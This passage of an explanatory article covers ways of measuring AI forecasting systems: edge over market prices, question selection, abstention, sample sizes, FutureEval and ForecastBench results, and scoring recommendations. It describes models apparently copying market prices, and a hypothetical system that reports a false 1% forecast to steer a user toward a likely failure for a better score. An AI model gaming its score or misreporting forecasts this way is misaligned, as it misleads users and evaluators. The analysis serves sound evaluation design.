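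If the event hadn't happened, the edge would have been 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The system gains on average only if such events happen more than 70% of the time. If they happen 80% of the time, as it predicts, its average edge is +0.04. That is small compared with the +0.12 or −0.28 from a single forecast, so a few good calls show little about skill.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) applies Murphy's split to a system's edge over the market. The uncertainty term cancels out because the system and the market answer the same questions, so a system can beat the market only through better discrimination, better calibration or both.

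A system that copies the market price has an edge of zero on every question. But its plain Brier score looks excellent, because market prices are good forecasts. ForecastBench gives competitors on its main leaderboard the market price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that copying this price gives a Brier score of 0.084 over 3,175 questions.

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that several models took the shortcut of copying market prices. GPT-4.5, the top model on market questions at the time, submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices. A high correlation doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would also come close to an accurate price, but 26 exact matches are hard to explain any other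 way.

Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries as of August 2026 and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly harsh on the entries because it uses the market price on the deadline, which is ten days newer than the one ForecastBench supplies. Even so, the entries did worse than a list of Brier scores would suggest.

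Trading profit is imperfect evidence of an edge because it also depends on how much a trader bets and when. A system that correctly gives an 80% chance to events the market prices at 60% still has an 89% chance of going broke within ten bets if it bets its whole account each time. A trader with no skill who buys fairly priced 95-cent contracts has a 60% chance of winning ten in a row.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six leading AI models traded real money for 57 days. Every model lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. The gap between two similar exchanges suggests that much besides forecasting ability affected the results. Profit shows whether anyone could have made money from the forecasts after fees, which edge can't, but edge is a better measure of accuracy.

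### Choosing easy questions

A proper score gives forecasters no reason to lie about a question, but it may give them a reason to skip it. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out which questions a forecaster should skip to protect a good average. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every event with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know the probability exactly, because their expected score would be worse than 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Any forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen their average whatever happened, because its best possible score is worse than 0.3² = 0.09.

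A developer can get an excellent Brier score without saying anything false by filling its record with near-certainties. Such a record leaves out the uncertain questions, which are often the ones on which people most want advice.

Developers can have good reasons for choosing their own questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) built a test from prediction markets on politics, economics and AI, leaving out sports and weather, perhaps because the developers wanted questions that matter more. The paper also reports results on ForecastBench, which makes the choice less worrying, but readers can't tell from the developers' own test how the system would have done on the questions they left out.

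The best remedy is for someone else to set the same questions for everyone, which also keeps a log complete. ForecastBench sets 500 every two weeks, half from prediction platforms and half generated from public data with templates fixed in advance. Questions set by an outsider can still be easy. Dominus found that the market price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100% on half of ForecastBench's market questions, which is another reason to report edge.

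Systems released a year apart can't answer the same live questions, so ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula for each question:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For market questions on the main leaderboard, difficulty is the market's Brier score. Suppose system A scores 0.18 on hard questions where the market scored 0.20, while system B scores 0.04 on easy ones where the market scored 0.03. B has a far better unadjusted score. If the average difficulty is 0.08, A's adjusted score is 0.06 and B's is 0.09, so A ranks higher.

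For questions built from public data, which have no market price, ForecastBench estimates every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty together, from all the forecasters' results. In a simulation that Dominus describes, the ranking adjusted this way correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for a ranking by plain Brier scores.

Adjustment works less well when forecasters have answered few of the same questions. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters (people with top records in earlier tournaments) had none in common, so Bastani and colleagues could compare them only through other models. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as time passes.

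Adjustment also doesn't completely remove the incentive to choose questions. Dominus found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market where the price is near 50%, so a developer free to choose could gain by picking uncertain questions instead of near-certain ones. The average difficulty of the questions also changes over time. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 without any change to their forecasts, because the newer questions were harder for the market. A score from April's leaderboard therefore can't be compared with one from August's, though scores from the same day are comparable.

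### Declining to answer

An adviser who doesn't know the answer should say so. But declining also improves a record that counts only the answers given. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a factual test called AA-Omniscience that lets models decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't get right.

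According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate in late October was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test's overall index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. For three of the models, the rate and the index together show roughly how often each was correct, was wrong, or declined to answer.

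| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when it answered | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% | 48 |

Of the three models, Opus gets the most questions right, Argon is the most reliable when it answers, and Carbon has the best index. A company could truthfully advertise any of them as the most accurate. The questions are about facts rather than future events, but the same problem arises when forecasters can skip questions.

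Buyers should therefore ask for *coverage*, the share of questions that the system answered, next to any score. ForecastBench requires 95% coverage for a place on its leaderboard and enters a forecast of 50% for each unanswered question. Each of those forecasts scores 0.25. An honest forecast of probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25, so answering honestly is never expected to score worse than skipping. The same score was too lenient for unopened sealed forecasts, but it works here because the developer has to decide whether to answer before the outcome is known.

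Average edge can also discourage useful answers. Suppose a crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a system has conclusive evidence that it won't happen. Answering 0% improves on the crowd, but the edge is only 0.05² = 0.0025, which would lower an average of +0.02. Sempere and Lawsen note that this problem disappears if the contest adds up the gains instead of averaging them. An organiser could also divide the total by the number of questions asked, including those the system skipped.

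However, totals can reward copying if the contest compares each forecaster's score with the others' average. Suppose two people say 40% and 80%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20. Someone who copies their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16, which beats the average score by 0.04, without knowing anything about the event. The copier would gain the same amount if the event didn't happen. Lawsen, then a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that copying the crowd on every question could bring a new user into the site's top 100 within months. The copier gains nothing if the baseline is the score of the crowd's combined forecast instead of its members' average score.

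### Answering late

An event may be much easier to predict a few hours ahead than a week ahead. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes a live forecasting benchmark called Prophet Arena, therefore warns against comparing plain Brier scores for forecasts made at different times. Prophet Arena excludes forecasts made in the three hours before an event settles, because those mostly reflect access to fresh news.

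ForecastBench's data show how much a developer could gain by answering late. Over the ten days before the deadline, the market's Brier score improved from 0.0843 to 0.0767 on the 3,175 questions where Dominus knew both the earlier and later prices. A developer who copied the later price and compared it with the earlier one would appear to have an edge of 0.0076.

Organisers can prevent this by fixing the time of each answer and recording the baseline at that moment. If a system can update its forecasts, organisers can score it separately at, say, 30 days, seven days and one day before the event. A buyer who needs a month's warning can then ignore the one-day results.

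### Contests that pay only the winner

Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate if only the top place matters, even when the contest uses a proper score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if it happens, so she thinks she has an 80% chance of the prize.

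Some contestants choose their predictions to improve their chances of winning a prize. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. He explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which won prizes. This took skill, but the predictions he submitted weren't simply his best estimates.

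Paying every forecaster according to their score solves this. When there can be only one prize, Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which better scores give better odds. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance of winning. The lottery then adds half the difference between their Brier scores to the better scorer's chance and subtracts it from the other's. The forecaster who believes the probability is 80% now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 80%, and 48.5% if she reports 100%.

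With one event, the lottery often picks the worse forecaster. When a contest has many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues propose running a separate lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the best forecaster is almost certain to win. They also prove that no contest that picks its winner without any randomness can always make honesty strictly the best choice.

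AI companies care more about customers than prize money, and they advertise ranks, as Preseen did with its first place out of 164. An organiser can't stop this by paying by score. Buyers can reduce the incentive by asking for the average edge and treating a first place alone as weak evidence.

### Deciding what happened

A scorer also needs to know what happened, and badly worded questions make that difficult. The human forecaster Alexander consulted about colds gave a range because his question was ambiguous and her answer depended on how she read it. A good question names the source of its answer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* includes a question about whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The UK's statistics office was to publish the answer on August 13. The word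 "first" matters because statisticians revise growth figures for years.

The scorer also has to decide when to count a question. One of ForecastBench's market questions, "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?", can settle early only as a yes. If an organiser scores questions as soon as they settle, the early results will contain too many yeses and make systems that give high probabilities look better than they are. Waiting for the deadline before counting either answer is safer.

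People may disagree about the outcome even when a question looks clear. Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to a vote by holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA. In March 2025, the voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with Donald Trump, although the two governments hadn't announced one. Polymarket acknowledged that this contradicted its own clarification of the rules but didn't refund the losing traders. Because of that decision, a system that had given the deal a 3% chance would have received a Brier score of 0.94 instead of 0.0009, where lower is better.

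Foresight Arena takes its outcomes from Polymarket, so its software would automatically copy a mistaken Polymarket verdict, even though Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call the process "trustless". An organiser could reduce the damage by naming an independent panel in advance to rule on disputed questions, and by publishing scores with and without those questions. The organiser shouldn't let developers decide which questions to cancel, because they could cancel the ones their systems got wrong.

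AI judges are cheap enough to settle thousands of questions, and benchmarks already use them for simpler marking. The methods page of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists an "Equality Checker LLM", a language model that checks answers. Judging whether two answers match is easier than working out what happened in a border clash when news reports conflict. If the judge and the forecaster use the same model, they may misread a question in the same way, and the judge would then mark a wrong forecast correct. A scorer could use a judge from a different company, save the evidence for each verdict, and have people recheck a random sample.

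### The State of AI Report's own grades

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them in the next edition. It has graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The report gives a reason for every verdict and has a stated policy of never editing the original wording.

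The overall success rate still depends heavily on how partial hits are counted. It is 48% if they count as misses, 57% with half credit and 67% if they count as hits. For the 2025 predictions alone, with two hits and five partials, it ranges from 20% to 70%. The authors advise readers to be suspicious of partials, but they have sometimes graded strictly. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. A year later they graded this a miss, although chips were central to US export controls by 2022.

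A bigger limitation is that the record has no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check calibration. The authors reasonably argue that 50% is the wrong benchmark because most of their predictions concern unlikely events. If they had given each prediction a 50% chance and a market had given each one 20%, their edge over the market would be about +0.08, counting partials as misses, which would be an outstanding result. If the market had also said 50%, their edge would be zero.

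They also choose the questions. Their analysis of the 2018 to 2024 editions gave half credit for partly correct predictions. Predictions about industry scored 75%, and those about geopolitics and investment scored 38%. An edition with more predictions about products and fewer about takeovers would probably score higher even if the forecasting were no better. The authors could now add a probability to each of the nine predictions for 2027 that are still open, and ask someone else to grade them.

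## How many predictions it takes to show skill, and what live AI records show

A complete, fairly scored record can still be too short to show whether a system has skill. In the earlier example, where the market's forecast is 60% and the system's correct forecast is 80%, the system's average edge is only +0.04. Luck can change the result on a single question by much more than that, so a short run of bad luck can hide real skill.

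### How noisy a measured edge is

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate the size of this noise. Let b be the baseline's probability, p the system's forecast, q the event's true chance, and X the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The edge on one question is

edge = (b − X)² − (p − X)²
= b² − p² − 2(b − p)X

The X² terms cancel, so chance affects only the last term. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of q(1 − q), and multiplying the outcome by 2(b − p) multiplies its variance by the square of that number:

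variance of the edge = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

In the example, this is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.0256. Its square root, 0.16, is the typical size of luck on one question, four times the +0.04 that the system gains from skill.

Bolder forecasts reveal more about skill, but the formula shows that they are also noisier.

Averaging over n independent questions divides the noise by √n. If a system typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points on questions near 50%, the standard error of its average edge is about 0.15/√n. With 350 questions, that is 0.008, the figure used earlier for the startup's 27 bots. A buyer can calculate the standard error without knowing the events' true probabilities, which nobody knows, by dividing the standard deviation of the question-by-question edges by √n.

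### How many questions a buyer should ask for

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov accept a 5% chance of crediting a system that has no edge and a 20% chance of missing a real one. Statisticians call this a test with 80% power. To meet both limits, the true edge has to be about 2.49 standard errors. An unskilled system has a 5% chance of scoring more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, and a skilled one needs another 0.842 to clear that bar 80% of the time. Setting the edge equal to 2.49 standard errors and solving for n gives

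n ≈ 6.2 × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / edge²

If a system differs from the market by 15 percentage points on questions near 50%, it takes about 350 settled questions to detect an edge of 0.02 and about 1,400 to detect an edge of 0.01.

The formula has separate inputs for the size of the edge and the gap d between the system's forecast and the market's, but for a calibrated system the two are linked. The expected edge on a question is (b − q)² − (p − q)², where b is the market's forecast, p is the system's forecast and q is the true chance. If p equals q, the expected edge is d², and showing skill takes about 6.2/d² questions.

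| Typical gap from the market | Expected edge | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.0225 | 275 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 620 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 2,500 |

The table gives 620 questions for an edge of 0.01, less than half of the 1,400 above. The larger number applies to an overconfident system, which moves 15 points away from the market when the truth is, on average, only about 11 points away. The extra movement makes its scores noisier without adding skill, so it needs more questions to show the same edge.

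Showing skill takes many questions when the market forecast is close to 0% or 100%, as it is for half of ForecastBench's market questions. If the market forecast is 3% and a system correctly forecasts 5%, the system needs about 2,900 such questions to show skill.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran a simulated contest with 350 questions in which three agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities. The agents' measured edges were still only +0.003 to +0.005, and the test couldn't distinguish any of them from zero. If the largest were an agent's true edge, detecting it would take more than three years at seven questions a week. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest waiting for at least 140 questions before ranking agents, which by their own formula is enough to detect an edge of about 0.03.

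### Questions that share an outcome

All of these figures hold only if the questions are independent. Suppose there are seven contracts on whether a ceasefire will survive until the end of May, June, July and so on, and a system gives each one a lower probability than the market does. If the ceasefire collapses in April, the system gets seven good scores for one correct judgement.

If questions come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth only

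n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With groups of seven and a correlation of 0.3, a record of 350 questions is worth 125. The smallest edge it can reliably show rises from 0.02 to about 0.033.

Foresight Arena picks heavily traded and trending markets, and one news story can make several markets trend at once. Its predictions may therefore not be independent, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov consider independence a reasonable assumption when topics vary. ForecastBench asks for forecasts for up to eight different dates on each question it builds from public data, so one mistaken view of a share price can count several times. A buyer can allow for this by averaging the edges within each topic and then calculating the standard error from the topic averages.

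### Watching a record until it looks good

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. On February 6, 2026, 25 days into the test, a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 was up 15.5%, but by March 9 it was down 20%. A company that could choose when to stop would have stopped on February 6 and truthfully reported a large gain.

Anyone who keeps checking a record and stops at a good moment will overstate its significance. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated the effect for a test with a 5% false alarm rate. If researchers repeat the test after each of ten equal batches of data and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to 19%, and with 50 batches it rises to 32%. About half of these false alarms would favour the developer, and a developer who can keep testing indefinitely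 will eventually get a favourable one.

The simplest protection is to fix the end date in advance, as a registry would require. Buyers who want to follow a record as it grows need a different kind of test. One version uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on every question at the market's odds, guided by the system's forecasts. When an event happens, the gambler's money grows or shrinks by a factor of p/b. When it doesn't happen, the factor is (1 − p)/(1 − b). If the market's prices are the true chances, the average factor is

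b × p/b + (1 − b) × (1 − p)/(1 − b) = p + (1 − p) = 1

so the bets are fair. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. A buyer can therefore look after every question and stop at any time. If the balance reaches $20, luck is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose the market price implies 50% each time and the system correctly estimates 65%. The gambler reaches $20 after about 70 questions on average. That is far fewer than 275 because the gambler is testing a claim that is easier to reject, that the market's prices are exactly right. If they were, a system that departed from them by 15 points would have an expected edge of −0.0225 instead of zero, so a skilled system stands out sooner. For buyers who want to know whether the average edge is above zero, *Comparing Sequential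 Forecasters*, by Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas, gives a margin of error that is wider than the usual one but remains valid however often anyone checks the results.

If several related questions are open at once, the gambler has to split the money between them, because betting the whole balance on each would let a single lucky judgement multiply it several times.

### Bots against professional forecasters

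Many claims that AI matches the best human forecasters are based on questions whose outcomes were already known. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that nobody had reliably reproduced those results on large sets of live questions. The best live comparison is FutureEval, a series of tournaments that Metaculus has run since 2024. Each season, ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site (the "Pros") answer the same questions as a team of ten bots.

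For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. If the Pros gave that outcome 50%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 41%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
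| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The newest result is in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, which reports that the Pros led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table follows from those two numbers.

The p-value means that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time, not that the teams have a 93.5% chance of being equally good. The interval shows that the summer data would also fit a bot team 6 points better or 6 points worse than the Pros. A small or noisy enough study will find "no significant difference" between almost any two forecasters.

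To show that two forecasters are about equal, we have to decide how large a gap would matter and check that the whole interval lies inside it. If a gap of 5 points is too small to matter (for example, 47.6% from the bots against 50% from the Pros), the spring interval just fits within 5 points either way, but the summer interval doesn't. The spring result is therefore better evidence of near-equality, even though its average is further from zero. Pooling the two seasons gives an average of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. The best bots are probably within a few points of the Pros, and either side could be ahead.

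The improvement since 2025 is much clearer, because the intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 don't overlap. The spring interval is also unusually narrow, perhaps partly because the two teams now give similar probabilities, which reduces the noise in the difference between them.

Even so, the Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions. If each team had an even chance of winning each question, a split that lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time. The bots nearly caught up on average because they won many questions by larger margins. The Pros' advantage is therefore clear from the count of wins but not from the average scores.

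### How Metaculus picks the bot team

If Metaculus picked the top bots and tested them on the same questions, lucky bots would make the team look better than it is. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how Metaculus avoids this by using separate questions for each step. The spring tournament had 327 questions, and Metaculus picked 100 of them at random for the Pros. It chose the ten bots that did best on the other 227, then compared their combined forecasts with the Pros' on the shared questions, 99 of which it could score. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

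Metaculus ranks bots by total score instead of average score, which rewards those that answer more questions. FutureSearch's bot had a top-five average but finished 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions that counted. Its high average on those 51 may reflect excellent forecasting or luck. Metaculus also gives less weight to some questions whose outcomes may be linked, but this made little difference in spring, when the same ten bots would have led without it.

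The near-tie with the Pros applies to a team of the best bots from a large field. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, about as badly as the top ten bots had done in 2024. A buyer who picks a bot without checking its record shouldn't expect the top team's accuracy. Individual bots did worse than the top team. In a combined summer ranking of individuals, Pros took six of the top ten places, including the first four.

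FutureEval less reliably distinguishes the leading bots from one another. The top ten in spring had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, where zero is the average bot's score, and their 95% intervals were typically about 8.5 points wide, so none was clearly better than the rest. Preseen's two entries came second and fifth, which is good evidence that they belong near the top, though it only weakly indicates which other leaders they can beat.

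Systems that differ in only one way are easier to compare. Metaculus ran eight pairs of its own bots. Both bots in a pair used the same model and instructions, but one was set to reason for longer, and that bot won in all eight pairs. If reasoning time made no difference and the results were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. The results aren't fully independent, because every pair answered the same questions, but they are still fairly strong evidence that longer reasoning helped.

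The Metaculus Cup, in which Preseen came third, gives much weaker evidence because it has only about fifty questions a season, and Alexander says every such contest involves "a heavy dose of luck". In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares these results to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen and might be expected to rate them more highly.

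### ForecastBench's finding of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. For each system, it tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a p-value of 0.14 is little evidence for it.

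The human sample in this comparison is small and dates from 2024. According to Dominus, it comes from 39 superforecasters, and only 57 of their market questions had settled by August 2026. The Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. FutureEval is better evidence of how AI compares with people because both answer the same questions at about the same time, so the result doesn't depend on an adjustment for difficulty.

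Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the market questions are too easy to look up. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data are sparse. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the point is sound because a tie on one kind of question doesn't establish a tie on another.

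ForecastBench is more useful for comparing systems with the market, because it records a price for every market question. None of the entries that Dominus tested beat that price after the correction for multiple tests, but two came close. Cassi's May 2026 entry had an edge of +0.022 (95% interval +0.006 to +0.040), and the superforecasters' median forecast had an edge of +0.017 (+0.002 to +0.035).

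Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi don't need the correction because other people had singled them out weeks before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human standard. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Institute singled it out for already doing well, probably on many of the same questions. A fairer test would use only questions that settled after the July announcement.

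Most systems forecast much better when they can see the market price. ForecastBench runs its own simple bots with and without the price and scores them on the Brier Index, where higher is better and answering 50% every time scores 50. The typical run scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored even higher, about 70.9.

### Six models trading real money

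Prediction Arena compares AI systems with the market by having them trade with money. The six models traded on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026, making decisions every 15 to 45 minutes without human approval. They all chose from the same 29 series of markets, on subjects such as weather, share indices and awards shows, and made 2,916 trades in total.

| Model | Return by February 14 | Return by March 9 |
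|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −4.4% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −30.8% |

The losses are good evidence that these models, with these tools, couldn't trade profitably on Kalshi that winter, but they don't show that the models' probabilities were worse than the market's. A trader who buys a contract at 50 cents may be able to sell it for only 48, and that loss adds up over hundreds of trades.

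The test also can't rank the models reliably. Each model could put up to 15% of its account into one market, and the gap between first and last place was about 15% of the starting money, so losing one maximum-size bet could have moved a model from first to last.

On Polymarket, the models could search for their own markets. Zhang and colleagues report an average loss of 1.1% across the six models, including one that made no trades there and so returned zero. The test version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions on Polymarket, which they highlight as the highest rate in the study. It made only 18 trades, so that rate represents at most ten wins out of 14 settled positions.

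In the paper's summary, Zhang and colleagues also highlight a 6% gain by Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of four newer models that traded with simulated money for three days. They acknowledge later in the paper that three days are too few for any statistical conclusion, and that market movements alone could explain a difference of 5% either way.

### Records that arrive too late

By the time an AI system's record is long enough to trust, the developer may well have replaced the system. Four of the six models in Prediction Arena had successors before the 57-day test ended. New systems appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days. Metaculus' spring tournament closed in mid-April, but Wilson didn't publish the analysis until September 2.

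Small differences in skill take the longest to establish. With questions like those in the spring tournament, detecting a true gap of one point between bots and Pros would take about 2,000 shared questions, or almost seven years at 99 questions a season and three seasons a year. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding, the software that directs a model's research and reasoning, is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. A developer whose advantage comes from scaffolding could therefore lose it to a plain bot on a newer model long before there were enough questions to show that the advantage existed.

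Developers have the same trouble improving their systems. For *Programming Prescience* (2026), Dhawka, Wilson and Head interviewed 15 prize-winning builders of forecasting bots, who often added complexity that didn't help and tested their bots piecemeal. Several used Metaculus' two-week tournaments to get quicker feedback. With 60 questions, such a tournament can reliably reveal only an edge of about 0.05 or more, far larger than most changes to a bot are likely to produce.

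The delay is much longer for long-range forecasts. A record of ten-year forecasts takes ten years to build, even if a developer asks its system 350 independent questions today. No AI system available now has such a record, and by the time one does, its developer will probably have stopped offering it.

A developer can get earlier feedback by scoring a forecast against a later market price instead of the outcome. If a ten-year contract is priced at 50%, its price might typically move 10 points in a year, while the outcome will be 50 points away. Scoring against the later price would then make the variance of the measured edge 25 times smaller. But the method assumes that the later price will be accurate. Suppose the market price is 50%, a system correctly forecasts 65%, and a year later the price has risen only to 55%. The system's forecast is 10 points from the new price and the old price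 is 5 points from it, so the system gets the worse score.

Testing a new model on questions from past years would avoid the wait for answers, if the developer could be sure the model had no access to them. For now, someone who wants advice about 2036 has to rely on records of questions that settled within weeks or months. ForecastBench includes questions about the same data series at several dates, so it could at least show whether a system's advantage shrinks as the dates get further away.

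## Scoring recommendations when the other option was never tried

Anyone can compare a forecast with what happened, but a recommendation has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody sees. If an AI system tells someone to take a job in another city and they're happy there a year later, the advice looks good, but they might have been even happier in the job they turned down.

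The value of advice is a difference:

gain = success rate when people follow the advice − success rate if the same people had done something else

Even a complete log contains only the success rate among people who took the advice, so a developer can get a high success rate with worthless advice. If a medical system tells 1,000 people with colds to drink hot lemon, perhaps 980 will feel better within two weeks. The success rate is 98%, but the gain from the advice is about zero because nearly all of them would have recovered without it.

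A system's track record also looks better if people consult it mostly on easy cases. Suppose one system's users would succeed 95% of the time whatever they did, while another system is used on hard cases and raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. The first system's recorded success rate is 35 points higher, even though only the second improves its users' results.

Advice against doing something may leave no outcome to score. If a system wrongly tells a tenant not to sue and the tenant follows the advice, no court rules on the case and the mistake never shows up as a failure. A developer that cares about its system's success rate therefore has a reason to make the system too cautious.

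Comparing people who followed the advice with people who ignored it doesn't reliably show whether the advice helped, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, people who ignore a recommendation to save more may be the ones with no money to spare.

### Forecasting every option

A developer can make a recommendation easier to check by logging a *conditional forecast* for each option before the user decides, such as "if you choose A, a 70% chance of success; if you choose B, 55%". Together, these forecasts imply that choosing A raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points. If the user chooses A, a scorer can treat the 70% like any other forecast, but can't score the 55% because B was never tried.

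Because the system influences which option the user takes, it also influences which of its forecasts gets a score. Suppose the system estimates that A has a 60% chance of success and B has 5%, and the user always takes the option with the higher forecast. If the system reports both estimates accurately, the user takes A and the system's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead reports a 1% chance for A, the user takes B, and the accurate 5% forecast for B has an expected score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The system therefore gets a better score by steering the user to an option with a 95% chance of failure, and its log would show excellent calibration.

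Scoring the improvement over a baseline leaves a similar problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which people bet on what would happen under each option. The decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she says so, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the forecast for B. If she pretends B is incompetent, the manager hires A and she is paid for correcting A's forecast.

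Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can make honesty the best policy in a decision market if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues proved that a scoring rule can do this for each forecast if, and only if, every option keeps some chance of being chosen. The condition is necessary because a forecaster has no reason to be careful about an option that nobody will try.

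To make honesty pay, the scorer divides the score by the probability with which the decision-maker chose that option:

score = s(forecast, outcome) / d

Here s is a proper score, such as the Brier score, and d is the probability of choosing the option that was taken. An option with a 5% chance of being chosen is scored one time in 20, but its score then counts 20 times as much. On average, the forecaster gets the same total as if someone had tried and scored every option.

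In the earlier example, suppose the user takes the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. An honest system now has an expected total of 0.24 + 0.0475, or about 0.29. If it claims that A has a 1% chance, its expected total rises to about 0.64, so lying makes its score much worse. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students prepare for every question if any question might be graded and the rarely graded ones count for more.

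The disadvantage is that the user must sometimes take an option that looks worse. Making this rarer makes the scores vary more widely, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. If an option has a one in 1,000 chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by 1,000, and a single case could outweigh the rest of the record.

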